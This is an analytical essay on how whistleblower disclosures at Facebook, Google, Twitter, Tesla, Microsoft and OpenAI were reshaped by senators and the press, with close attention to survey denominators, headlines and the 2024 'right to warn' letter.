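Davis did tell Klobuchar that the finding covered only girls who already reported the problem. Klobuchar replied that she had five minutes and would put the point on the record. Later accounts moved further from the survey. On 20 October, Blumenthal (2021) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about reports that Facebook knew Instagram could cause "destructive and lasting harms" to many teenagers. The body-image survey covered problems in the past 30 days, so it contained no evidence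 about lasting harm.

Haugen's own words were also stronger than this research. In her prepared statement, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), she described a "profit optimizing machine" that generates self-harm and self-hate, especially among vulnerable groups such as teenage girls, and said Facebook's research had repeatedly confirmed these problems. During the hearing, a Facebook spokesman pointed out that she had not worked on child safety or Instagram. She had no direct knowledge of the subject from her job, so on this topic she was herself an intermediary, passing on the work of researchers whose names Facebook blacked out of the slides.

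### Sixteen teenagers

A figure about suicidal thoughts changed even more. It came from a different survey, of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers, which Facebook's researchers presented in October 2019. On one slide, the share who traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram was 6% in the United States and 13% in Britain. In its notes on the slides, Facebook (2019) says the percentages represent 16 people.

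Sixteen out of 2,605 is about 0.6%. The slide's percentages are much higher because the chart left out everyone who reported no problems and everyone who had problems but said none of them had started on Instagram. The second omission alone roughly doubled the figures.

Wells and colleagues gave the percentages as shares of "teens who reported suicidal thoughts". That description is much too broad because it includes teenagers who said that none of their problems had started on Instagram. The calculation had left those teenagers out, which roughly doubled the figures. At the hearing, Senator Edward Markey said that 6% of American teen users traced their desire to kill themselves to Instagram. By the Journal's count, about 22 million American teenagers logged on each day, so 6% would be about 1.3 million of them. The raw survey share would give about 135,000, and the survey was too small and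 unrepresentative to support even that estimate.

Senator Ted Cruz read out the Journal's sentence without its opening words, which limited the figures to teenagers who had reported suicidal thoughts. He then told Davis that Facebook's research had found its products were making teenage girls "significantly more likely to kill themselves", and asked how many children had died because of them. The survey had measured neither suicide nor the risk of it. This was the most serious change to the Instagram findings, because Cruz presented a few teenagers' recollections of where a feeling began as evidence that Facebook knew it was causing deaths.

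### Facebook's answer

Some of Facebook's corrections were sound. Raychoudhury pointed out that on 11 of the 12 problems, more of the affected girls said Instagram had made things better than said it had made them worse. For loneliness, 51% said better and 13% said worse. The Journal's article left this out, and readers would have judged the slide differently if they had known it.

But Raychoudhury also wrote that the slide showed "that Instagram helps many teens who are struggling". This claim relies on the same small groups and self-reports that the company's notes describe as unfit for causal conclusions. By that standard, the survey cannot show whether Instagram helps or harms girls.

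Facebook also chose which research to argue about. Both sets of slides it released dated from 2019. According to Axios' *Senators grill Facebook over Instagram's impact on teens* (2021), senators cited later work, including a 2020 survey of more than 50,000 users that found greater body-image concerns among teenagers and women, and a 2021 report that found a quarter of teen girls often felt worse about themselves after using Instagram. The Journal described surveys that matched tens of thousands of people's answers with records of what they had seen on the app. These studies had much larger samples but no phrase as memorable as "one in three".

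NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think about teens* (2021) called the body-image result "a subset of a subset of a subset". It also quoted the psychologist Candice Odgers, who said that most teenagers will say social media harms them if asked, while studies using objective measures find little or no connection. NPR disclosed that Facebook is a financial supporter and that the reporter's husband worked there. Even so, she returned to the slides and counted the respondents, which most coverage had not done.

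### What dropped out

Haugen told Smith that she had started the project because she thought "the global South is in danger". In her Senate testimony, she warned that events in Myanmar and Ethiopia were only the opening chapters of a terrifying story. The three senators who spoke before her focused on children, privacy and the power of technology companies, and none named either country.

She also told the consortium that the Journal could have published more about countries where English is not the main language. Bringing in more newsrooms partly made up for this. AP reported on the trafficking of Filipina housemaids through Facebook, and several outlets covered anti-Muslim hate speech in India. But the first articles were mostly about the 2020 American election and the attack on the Capitol.

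Experiments also got less attention than the surveys, although they are a much better guide to cause and effect. In an experiment, the company changes the app for some users and compares them with others. Wells and colleagues described one, Project Daisy, in which Facebook hid the count of "likes" on posts. Employees reported no change in overall measures of well-being. Executives still argued for letting users hide the counts, partly because parents and the press would welcome it.

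At the September hearing, Markey asked Davis to promise that no platform for children would have like buttons, and neither of them mentioned the Daisy experiment. It was relevant evidence that the Journal had already published, although it did not involve the under-13s Markey was worried about.

Nieman Lab's *I'm in the consortium possessing the leaked Facebook documents. Let's dissolve it* (2021), by the newsletter writer Alex Kantrowitz, mentions another experiment. The day after joining the consortium, he wrote that he had found a document about a test in which Facebook almost entirely turned off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of its users. Outside researchers could not get the document, but the results would have interested them because much of the argument about Facebook concerned how its ranking affects people.

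Kantrowitz wanted the consortium to release the documents steadily to the public until it was no longer needed. He noted that all its members came from North America and Europe, although Facebook's decisions affected billions of people elsewhere. He accepted that the files were too poorly redacted to put online as they were, and that some raised national security questions.

In November 2021 Gizmodo, a technology news site, said it would publish as many of the documents as possible. By then about 300 journalists, most of them Western, had access. Gizmodo recruited academics and a civil liberties technologist to help, and planned to have local experts review any document about another country. It wanted to protect people's privacy and avoid showing criminals and spies how to evade Facebook's controls. The first batch appeared in April 2022, seven months after the Journal's first article and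 long after most of the public argument. Other documents stayed private, so readers still had to rely on journalists' accounts of them.

### The European and British laws

The European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act were both in draft before Haugen's disclosures became public, so the disclosures cannot have prompted either law, though supporters sometimes credit her with shaping them. The European Commission published its proposal on 15 December 2020, within weeks of her first meeting with Horwitz and nine months before his newspaper's series. The proposal already required very large platforms to assess the risks they create, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The British government published its draft bill on 12 May 2021, after a policy paper in 2019, and the draft already included duties to protect children from harmful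 content.

She could still have influenced the later stages. Morris reports that by late October 2021 she had spoken to lawmakers in Britain and France and to a member of the European Parliament. She gave evidence to the British parliamentary committee examining the draft bill on 25 October, the day the embargo ended, and to a European Parliament committee on 8 November. The British committee quoted her in its December report. The bill became law as the Online Safety Act in October 2023.

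The final European law, which negotiators agreed in April 2022, differs from the Commission's proposal in ways that fit her evidence. It bans advertising that targets minors by profiling them, and it adds serious harm to mental well-being to the risks that platforms must assess. But the European Parliament had called for limits on targeted advertising in October 2020, before she copied anything for the Journal. She is more likely to have influenced the addition about mental well-being, though the timing alone cannot show who persuaded the negotiators. The leak probably gave supporters of both laws better arguments and more public attention, but it did not give either law its basic design.

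Some American senators also treated the documents as support for plans they already had. Markey used the September hearing to reintroduce a bill on children's websites, and Senator John Thune used his questions to promote two bills of his own on content moderation and algorithms.

### What a document lets outsiders check

Facebook disputed what the Instagram slides meant, but it confirmed they were genuine by releasing annotated copies. Once both sides accepted the slides' text, anyone could look up the denominator, including people who trusted neither Haugen nor Facebook. The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, also confirmed in 2025 that its leaked chatbot rules were genuine.

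Unlike a leaked document, testimony gives readers no original text to compare with the coverage. In October 2021 a second former employee told the SEC in a sworn statement that a Facebook communications official had once dismissed a scandal as a "flash in the pan" and said the company was "printing money in the basement". Facebook replied that the Washington Post had based a story on a single source without apparent corroboration, and readers had no way to settle the dispute.

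Dated documents also let outsiders compare what a company knew with what it said. In August 2021 Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether Facebook's research had ever found negative effects on young people's mental health. Facebook answered that it knew of no consensus about how much screen time is too much. Blumenthal called this reply "simply untrue". Strictly, it was evasive, since the senators had not asked about screen time. Without the slides, the senators could have suspected that Facebook was withholding something but could not have shown what.

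Still, the slides were only summaries, chosen by one insider from the material she could reach. They did not include each respondent's answers, so outsiders could find the missing denominator but could not redo the analysis. At the September hearing, Senator Ben Ray Luján asked Davis several times whether Facebook would release the data with personal details removed. She said the company was looking for ways to release more research but did not commit to releasing the data.

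## Other technology cases, compared by the route each concern took

Haugen had copies of internal documents and chose her own reporter. Insiders in six other technology cases had different evidence or reached the public by different routes. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in a dispute over a research paper. In 2022 Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, accused the company of deceiving regulators. Lukasz Krupski, a Tesla service engineer in Norway, gave internal files to a German newspaper, which published its findings in 2023. In 2024 Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, wrote to a regulator about the company's image generator.

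| Case | Concern in the insider's terms | Told first | Carried by | Version that became famous | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Google should stay out of "the business of war" | Google's chief executive, by petition | Gizmodo and other press; academics | Google staff revolt over drone contract | Google left Maven and ruled out AI weapons, but not military work |
| Dragonfly (Poulson) | Accepting censorship to enter China was a "forfeiture of our values" | His managers | The Intercept; senators | Scientist quits over censored search | Google called the work exploratory, then ended it |
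| Gebru | Large language models carry risks that need more thought | Google's publicity and policy staff | Her tweets; Platformer; MIT Technology Review | Google fires a prominent Black researcher for speaking out | Google changed its rules on diversity, staff exits and research approval |
| Zatko | Twitter's security was dire and it misled its board, users and regulators | Fellow executives | Whistleblower Aid; Congress; press | Twitter lied to Elon Musk about bots | Twitter denied it; Musk's lawyers used it in court |
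| Krupski | Fire hazards, then exposed personal data and neglected safety complaints | Elon Musk, by email | Handelsblatt | "My autopilot almost killed me" | Tesla took him to court; data-protection authorities opened inquiries |
| Jones | The tool made harmful images even from harmless prompts, and Microsoft marketed it as safe for everyone | Microsoft | CNBC | Microsoft's AI draws demons and sexualised women | The regulator acknowledged his letter; Microsoft blocked some prompts |

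### A petition and a resignation at Google

In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018). IT-Online (2018) printed a petition in which employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project, known as Maven, and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". More than 3,100 people signed it, and some employees resigned. In *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*, Casilli (2018) published a letter of support from academics and noted that Google responded in June with principles that ruled out AI weapons but allowed other military work.

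Google also withdrew from Maven, so the staff got their first request and part of their second. The petition was short and newspapers could quote it directly, which left little room for distortion. Its effect outside Google is less clear. *Jack Poulson*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, says that Amazon and Microsoft won military contracts worth $50 million when Google pulled out.

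Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist who worked on Google's search systems, became the best-known critic of Dragonfly. Like most of his colleagues, he learned about the project from The Intercept, a news site that had obtained leaked documents. He asked his managers where Google's ethical limits lay, then circulated a resignation letter inside the company on 20 August 2018. The Intercept (2018) interviewed him in September and published the full letter six days later. He explained that resigning before Google made a final decision gave him some chance of changing it, which in Hirschman's terms made his exit a form of voice.

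By then, six senators had already written to Pichai, on 3 August (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2018). Poulson sent his own letter to the Senate just before a hearing on 26 September. According to Boing Boing (2018), he wrote that the prototype blocked searches such as "student protest" and made it easier to track users with politically sensitive interests. The Intercept (2018) reported that he also told senators some employees may have "actively subverted" an internal privacy review.

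Google said the work was exploratory and not close to launch. Its director of security and privacy rejected later reports that managers had sidelined her teams. An engineer on the project had written an internal memo describing development as much further along than Google said, and AIWI describes reports that Google's personnel department ordered employees to delete it. In December Amnesty International USA (2018) asked a House committee to press Pichai to drop Dragonfly. A Google vice-president told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended it. Because many people were pressing Google to drop the project, nobody can say how much difference Poulson made, and AIWI cautions that he was not solely responsible.

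Anonymous insiders disclosed Dragonfly through The Intercept, and nearly 1,400 employees signed a letter against it after the report came out. Gizmodo mistakenly wrote that Dragonfly became public after the letter, which credited the employees' open protest with the insiders' disclosure.

### Gebru's paper and her dismissal

MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarized a draft by Gebru and her co-authors, which one of them, Emily Bender of the University of Washington, had supplied. The draft described four risks of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Training them uses a lot of energy and money. Their training data is too large for anyone to check properly for racist or sexist language. They draw research effort away from systems that might understand language. Their fluent text can fool people.

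Gebru had told Google's publicity and policy staff about the paper before she wrote it. In November 2020 a vice-president told her to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she replied with a six-page document and received only another request to confirm she had complied.

She then emailed an internal list called Brain Women and Allies. The email, published in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, never mentions language models. It presents the order to retract an unnamed paper as one example of Google silencing marginalised staff. On 2 December, in a tweet quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, she said that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had fired her for this email. The next day Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*,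 reported that she said she had lost her job for criticising the company's commitment to diversity.

Gebru's public account began with the personnel dispute, and reporters did the same. The paper's technical argument became public within about a week, because Bender had a copy and a tenured job outside Google. By 9 December, Fortune (2020) was asking whether Google had tried to conceal ethical concerns about language models. Members of Congress later wrote to Pichai about bias in these models, corporate influence on research and Google's lack of diversity. They cited MIT Technology Review's coverage, according to *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*, a newsletter post from Alphabet workers.

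Google's account differs on several points. Dean told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google had accepted her resignation. She said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday, and that Google cut off her account before she returned. Platformer did not publish the email in which she set her conditions, so its readers cannot tell whether that email amounted to a resignation.

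Two of Dean's other statements can be checked, and both were distortions too. He wrote that Gebru had told colleagues to stop work on critical diversity programmes. She had told them to stop writing documents, which she thought achieved nothing, and to put pressure on leaders instead. He also wrote that the draft paper disregarded work on efficiency and bias. The draft that MIT Technology Review read mentioned such work but argued that it was not enough. Dean's complaint about the short notice may still be right.

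Google's response dealt mostly with the personnel dispute. In February 2021 it tied senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals, added staff to help retain employees and promised new procedures for sensitive departures, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). It would not say what its internal inquiry had found. Dean also promised a clearer process for approving papers, but a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV noted that he had not said whether the ethics team could criticise technology that Google sells.

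The dismissal gave the paper's argument a much larger audience, though many of those people first heard about it as an employment dispute. VentureBeat reported that the story was among the most popular AI news of 2020. The paper, a survey of known problems with language models, would probably not have reached Congress so quickly without the dismissal.

### Zatko's complaint and Musk's lawsuit

Zatko reported his findings to Twitter's other senior executives in February 2021, three months after he joined. According to his lawyers, the company then had him brief the board orally instead of sending a detailed written report. Twitter fired him in January 2022. On 6 July his lawyers sent Whistleblower Aid's *Protected & Sensitive Whistleblower Disclosure* (2022) to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. ASIS International reported that a redacted copy also went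 to congressional committees. The Washington Post published the complaint in August.

Zatko's main allegation was that Twitter had never complied with a 2011 FTC order to protect users' data. He said that about half the company's employees had access to live systems and user data, and that about once a week the company had a security incident serious enough to report to a government agency.

Musk had agreed to buy Twitter that April and was now trying to withdraw, partly because he doubted its figures on automated spam accounts. Fortune (2022) suggested after Zatko's complaint that Musk might be right. Musk's lawyers had already subpoenaed Zatko, according to Good Morning America, and in September they asked the court to let them add the allegations to their case.

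The complaint had made this easy. Its first detailed section is headed "Lying about Bots to Elon Musk" and runs for more than 20 paragraphs before the lawyers call bots "just the tip of the iceberg". They wrote that Zatko began preparing his disclosures in early March, before Musk showed any interest in buying Twitter. That may well be true of the security allegations, but the section on Musk responds to tweets from May, so someone must have added it later.

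The dispute about bots also turned on a denominator. Twitter said that spam made up less than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", the accounts it counted for advertisers. Musk wanted to know the share among all active accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that Twitter counted 200 million accounts, of which 8 million were spam, and left out another 50 million active accounts, of which 30 million were spam. Twitter's figure would be

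8 / 200 = 4%,

while the answer to Musk's question would be

(8 + 30) / (200 + 50) ≈ 15%.

Both figures would be correct. Zatko's lawyers accused the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, of lying about how keen Twitter was to find spam, but said his other tweets relied on misleading wordplay. They even wrote that Twitter did a decent job of keeping bots out of the accounts it counted. The complaint therefore supported Musk's suspicion that the 5% figure measured the wrong thing, but did not show that the figure was false.

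Twitter told CNN (2022) that it had fired Zatko for poor performance and that his account was inaccurate and lacked context. In court its lawyers said that bots were not part of his job and that he had a "huge ax to grind", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). But the complaint lists among his responsibilities a division that removed spam and bots. The judge declined to comment on the merits at that stage, and Musk completed the purchase in October without a trial.

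Musk's lawyers even used Zatko's severance, telling the Delaware Court of Chancery that Twitter had needed Musk's consent for the $7.75 million agreement it signed with Zatko eight days before his complaint. A party to a lawsuit has no reason to repeat the parts of a disclosure that don't help its case, and Zatko's claims about weak access controls helped Musk's case less than his claims about bots. The FTC announced a $150 million fine against Twitter over users' data in May 2022, but that was before the complaint, so the complaint cannot have led to it.

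### Evidence that reporters could test

Krupski's first concern was about fire safety. In 2019 he injured himself pulling a burning component out of a Tesla at a motor show. Musk emailed to thank him and invited further feedback, so Krupski told him about flammable materials and missing fire extinguishers in the service area. According to AIWI's *Lukasz Krupski*, his manager soon told him that these emails had caused trouble, and Tesla moved him to a less visible job. AIWI asks insiders to review its case studies but does not contact the companies.

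In 2021 Krupski found that he could open almost any Tesla file, including Musk's personal data and years of customer complaints. He reported to the SEC and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in November. Tesla dismissed him the next month, and he took the files anonymously to Handelsblatt, a German business newspaper. They contained about 2,400 complaints of unexpected acceleration and 1,500 of unexpected braking.

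Handelsblatt spent six months on the story and contacted customers, who confirmed that they had complained. The customers knew what had happened in their own cars, so this corroborated the complaints, but it could not establish that Tesla's software had caused each incident. CleanTechnica's *Tesla 100 GB Data Bomb Turned Over To Handelsblatt* (2023) gives the headline in English as "'My autopilot almost killed me'", followed by a line about doubts over Musk's promises. The exposed personal data, which had also troubled Krupski, was less prominent, but it led German and Dutch authorities to open data-protection inquiries, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Lukasz Krupski*.

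Tesla obtained an injunction to stop Krupski from sharing the data, and police searched his home. In 2024 a Norwegian court lifted the injunction, and he won compensation for retaliation, though other disputes continued. According to AutoUA, Tesla maintains that Autopilot is safer than a human driver. AIWI lists Tesla's recall of two million vehicles in December 2023 among the outcomes of the case. But NHTSA opened the investigation that led to the recall in August 2021, three months before Krupski contacted the agency, so he can at most have added to that investigation.

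Jones's evidence was even easier to test. In late 2023 he found a way round some of the safeguards on DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. His letters, collected in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), show that he told Microsoft first and it sent him to OpenAI. On 14 December he posted a letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend the model. He says Microsoft's lawyers demanded, through his manager, that he delete it and never explained why. Jones did not know whether Microsoft, which had an observer on that board, had passed the letter on.

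His concern changed as he tested the tool. In December he was worried about people who deliberately evaded the safeguards. By March he was more worried about harmless requests, such as the prompt "car accident", which sometimes produced a sexualised woman beside the car. He urged Microsoft to withdraw the product, then at least to add warnings and raise the app's age rating. On 6 March 2024 he asked the FTC to help educate the public and to work with companies on disclosing risks.

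The headline of ABC17 News' *Microsoft employee* says the tool should be removed. Jones had asked Microsoft to do that, but he asked the FTC for something milder. Windows Central led with demons, Darth Vader and mutilated children, none of which appear in his letter to the FTC. However, the tool did produce similar images when CNBC, which broke the story, entered its own prompts.

This kind of check does not require trusting the insider or the company. It shows that a tool can produce such an image, but not how often it does. The evidence can also disappear, since Microsoft blocked some of the prompts within days, including "pro choice", and later attempts would have given a different result. The Durango Herald reported that the company had responded to the letters by pointing to its "robust internal reporting channels". Jones had written that one of these was an email address that reached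 five people and gave no tracking number. According to Fortune (2024), the FTC confirmed receiving his letter but would not comment further.

### What famous cases leave out

A single case can show that a route is possible. For example, Google ended a project that its staff had opposed, and a service engineer won in court against Tesla.

These cases cannot show how often a route works, because success helps make a case famous. Suppose 100 insiders try the same route and 10 of them get their company to change course. If nine of the successes but only five of the 90 failures become well known, the route will appear to have worked in nine of 14 cases, or 64% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

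The definition of success matters too. AIWI's *Case Studies*, which covers Haugen and four of these insiders, reports that every named case had some effect on the company, but it counts increased public scrutiny as an effect. Almost any case famous enough to be in the collection would have drawn more public scrutiny. If Jones had deleted his LinkedIn post and stopped there, the collection would probably not have included his case.

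## The right-to-warn letter: comparing the text with the reports of it

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff speak about risks. It followed a dispute about OpenAI's contracts that had started less than three weeks earlier. The letter is short and public, so readers can compare it with the news reports line by line, as they can with Facebook's slides.

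### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), which explained why former OpenAI staff had said so little about the company. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

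Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published a second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. They included a letter, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, that required departing staff to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held the equity. Those documents contained the same 60-day condition and allowed OpenAI to cut a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero. They cast doubt on his claim that he had not known about the provision but do not disprove it, because he may have signed them without reading the clauses.

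His claim that OpenAI had never clawed back equity may be true, but it left out that OpenAI could also restrict former employees' ability to sell their shares. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could usually sell only at tender offers, which the company organised. When one former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI told him that he would not be eligible for future tender offers, which would have left him with shares he could not sell. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

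In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when departing employees asked for more time to get legal advice.

OpenAI reversed the policy within a week of Piper's first article. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accurately described this as releasing "a majority" of them. The day after OpenAI sent out its messages, Jacob Hilton, who had left more than a year earlier, posted that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity (reproduced in Fortune, 2024). *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, noted how few others had publicly confirmed their release. Outsiders therefore still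 could not tell whether a silent former employee had no criticism to make or was still bound by a contract.

Quartz called the agreements "non-disparagement agreements (NDAs)", although NDA usually means non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI had given up only its ban on criticism, so its former staff still had to keep confidential information secret.

### How a complaint to the SEC reached the press

In June 2024 one or more anonymous insiders filed a complaint about OpenAI's contracts with the SEC, the regulator that Haugen and Zatko had also used. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with a seven-page letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from his firm, lists four alleged violations:

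- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements confidential even if the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

A regulator can check all four by reading the contracts, without deciding whether any AI model is dangerous. Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, make the company tell past and present staff about their rights, fine it for each improper agreement, and have it correct its culture of secrecy.

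The letter reached the newspapers through Congress. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) says the paper obtained it from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements. His office also gave a copy to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) also quotes the letter. Grassley's office told the Associated Press that the whistleblowers had provided it, although Kohn's firm called it "leaked", which suggests that someone released it against their wishes. The three news organisations could each confirm what the letter contained, but they had not independently confirmed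 its allegations.

The Post's first sentence was about staff being unable to warn regulators of "the grave risks its technology may pose to humanity". None of the four alleged violations mentions such risks, although the consent rule would have covered warnings about them. Kohn's letter had already made this connection, citing the risks of irresponsible AI deployment as a reason to investigate.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The second point did not address the allegations about consent and rewards. Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation.

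Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for the revised agreements and the number of times employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities. He cited the Post's article as evidence of harm, but the Post had based that article on the letter it had obtained from his own office. Citing the article made the complaint seem better supported without adding evidence, although Grassley also told Altman that he had the letter itself.

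### Four principles and thirteen signatories

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, address AI companies in general, and the body of their letter does not name any. They begin with their belief in AI's benefits, then list its risks and say they hope that these can be adequately reduced. They argue that companies know a great deal about the limits of their systems and safeguards but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell civil society. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stop them. The signatories therefore ask companies to commit to four principles:

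1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns with the public or any of those bodies, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property have appropriate protection.
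4. It will not retaliate against current or former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accept that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They also accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first. Until then, they want employees to remain free to go to the public.

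Seven of the letter's thirteen signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had all left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. The six anonymous signatories were two former OpenAI employees and all four of the current OpenAI employees who signed. In total, eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind.

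Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Their support gave it more authority, but they were not giving first-hand accounts of OpenAI.

Kohn disagreed with the signatories' claim that ordinary whistleblower protection is insufficient. According to Whistleblower Network News, he said about 45 states have public policy exceptions that should cover someone with a valid concern about a catastrophic impact, even if the company has broken no law. Bullock and Arnold are much less confident of this. They report that the dispute over OpenAI's exit papers helped persuade lawmakers that a new law was needed.

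OpenAI told Axios that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and safety leaders (*OpenAI insiders' call*). The hotline met part of the letter's second principle, but the signatories also wanted a route to regulators and an independent organisation, and anonymity that employees could verify.

### The interview published with the letter

According to VentureBeat, the public first heard of the letter from a New York Times article on the same day. Its reporter, Kevin Roose, drew on the letter and interviews, mainly with Kokotajlo, who had helped organise the letter. The version reprinted by the NZ Herald opens with insiders describing "a culture of recklessness and secrecy" at OpenAI. Lawrence Lessig, who had also advised Haugen, represented the group without charge.

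Kokotajlo went well beyond the letter. He said that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do anything a human can. He put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. He also wanted governments to regulate the industry, while the letter made requests only of companies.

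An attentive reader of Roose's article could mostly tell what came from the letter and what came from the interview, but later accounts often merged the two. For example, *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, repeated the Times's account of the insiders' warning and urged readers to press Congress for more systematic regulation.

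### Extinction in the headlines

The letter mentions extinction once, at the end of a list of risks that starts with inequality, manipulation and misinformation. Several headlines put it first, including Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'* and Digital Trends' *AI researchers warn of 'human extinction' threat without further oversight*. Tom's Guide's headline began *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* but also mentioned whistleblower protection.

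The signatories did write that losing control of autonomous AI systems could result in extinction, so these headlines were not false, but they presented one item of background as the main news. Robson (2024), in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*, also changed the argument by describing misinformation and inequality as problems that could eventually lead to extinction. The letter lists these as separate risks and links only the loss of control to possible extinction.

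The New York Post article *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT* (Barrabi, 2024) correctly attributed the 70% estimate to Kokotajlo, but a photo caption said the signatories considered AI a greater threat to human survival than climate change. The signatories had not compared the two, though Hinton had a year earlier. TIME's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public* stated another passage more strongly than the signatories had. They had written that AI companies hold private information about risks and that not all of them would share it voluntarily, but they did not accuse either company of hiding a particular danger.

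The Washington Post made the risk sound smaller than the letter did. In the passage quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI, Anthropic & Google DeepMind employees warn about AI risks* (2024), the Post wrote that AI systems could become autonomous and "cause significant death", which is much less than extinction.

A PBS NewsHour segment by Bennett and Hudgins the next day barely discussed the request for procedures. Geoff Bennett mentioned whistleblower protection in his introduction and asked what specifically the signatories wanted. His guest, the NPR reporter Bobby Allyn, replied that they thought OpenAI was too eager for profit and released products too quickly, but he named none of the four principles. Bennett then quoted the extinction clause and asked, to laughter, what these people knew that everyone else did not. Allyn talked about "killer robots" marching around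 cities, which the letter does not mention, and then about deepfakes and misinformation.

Most of the written articles were better than this. Barrabi, Axios and VentureBeat all explained the letter's requests, so anyone who read past the headline would have learned that it was about more than extinction. Headlines had also been the weakest part of the coverage of the Facebook documents.

### One signatory's old job

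Nanda's entry at the end of the letter reads "currently Google DeepMind, formerly Anthropic". Barrabi, Digital Trends and TechRepublic all listed Anthropic among the companies whose current and former employees had signed. The Washington Post wrote of "current and former employees at Anthropic and Google's DeepMind".

This wording is just about defensible, since Nanda used to work at Anthropic. But Nanda was the only named signatory with a link to the company, and nobody signed as a current Anthropic employee. Readers would naturally have concluded that staff at a third leading AI company were raising the alarm about their own employer, which made the protest look broader than it was. Barrabi also asked Anthropic for comment and reported that it had not replied.

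Robins-Early's Guardian report, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*, avoids the mistake with a few more words. It counts two current or former Google DeepMind employees and adds that one of them "previously worked at Anthropic".

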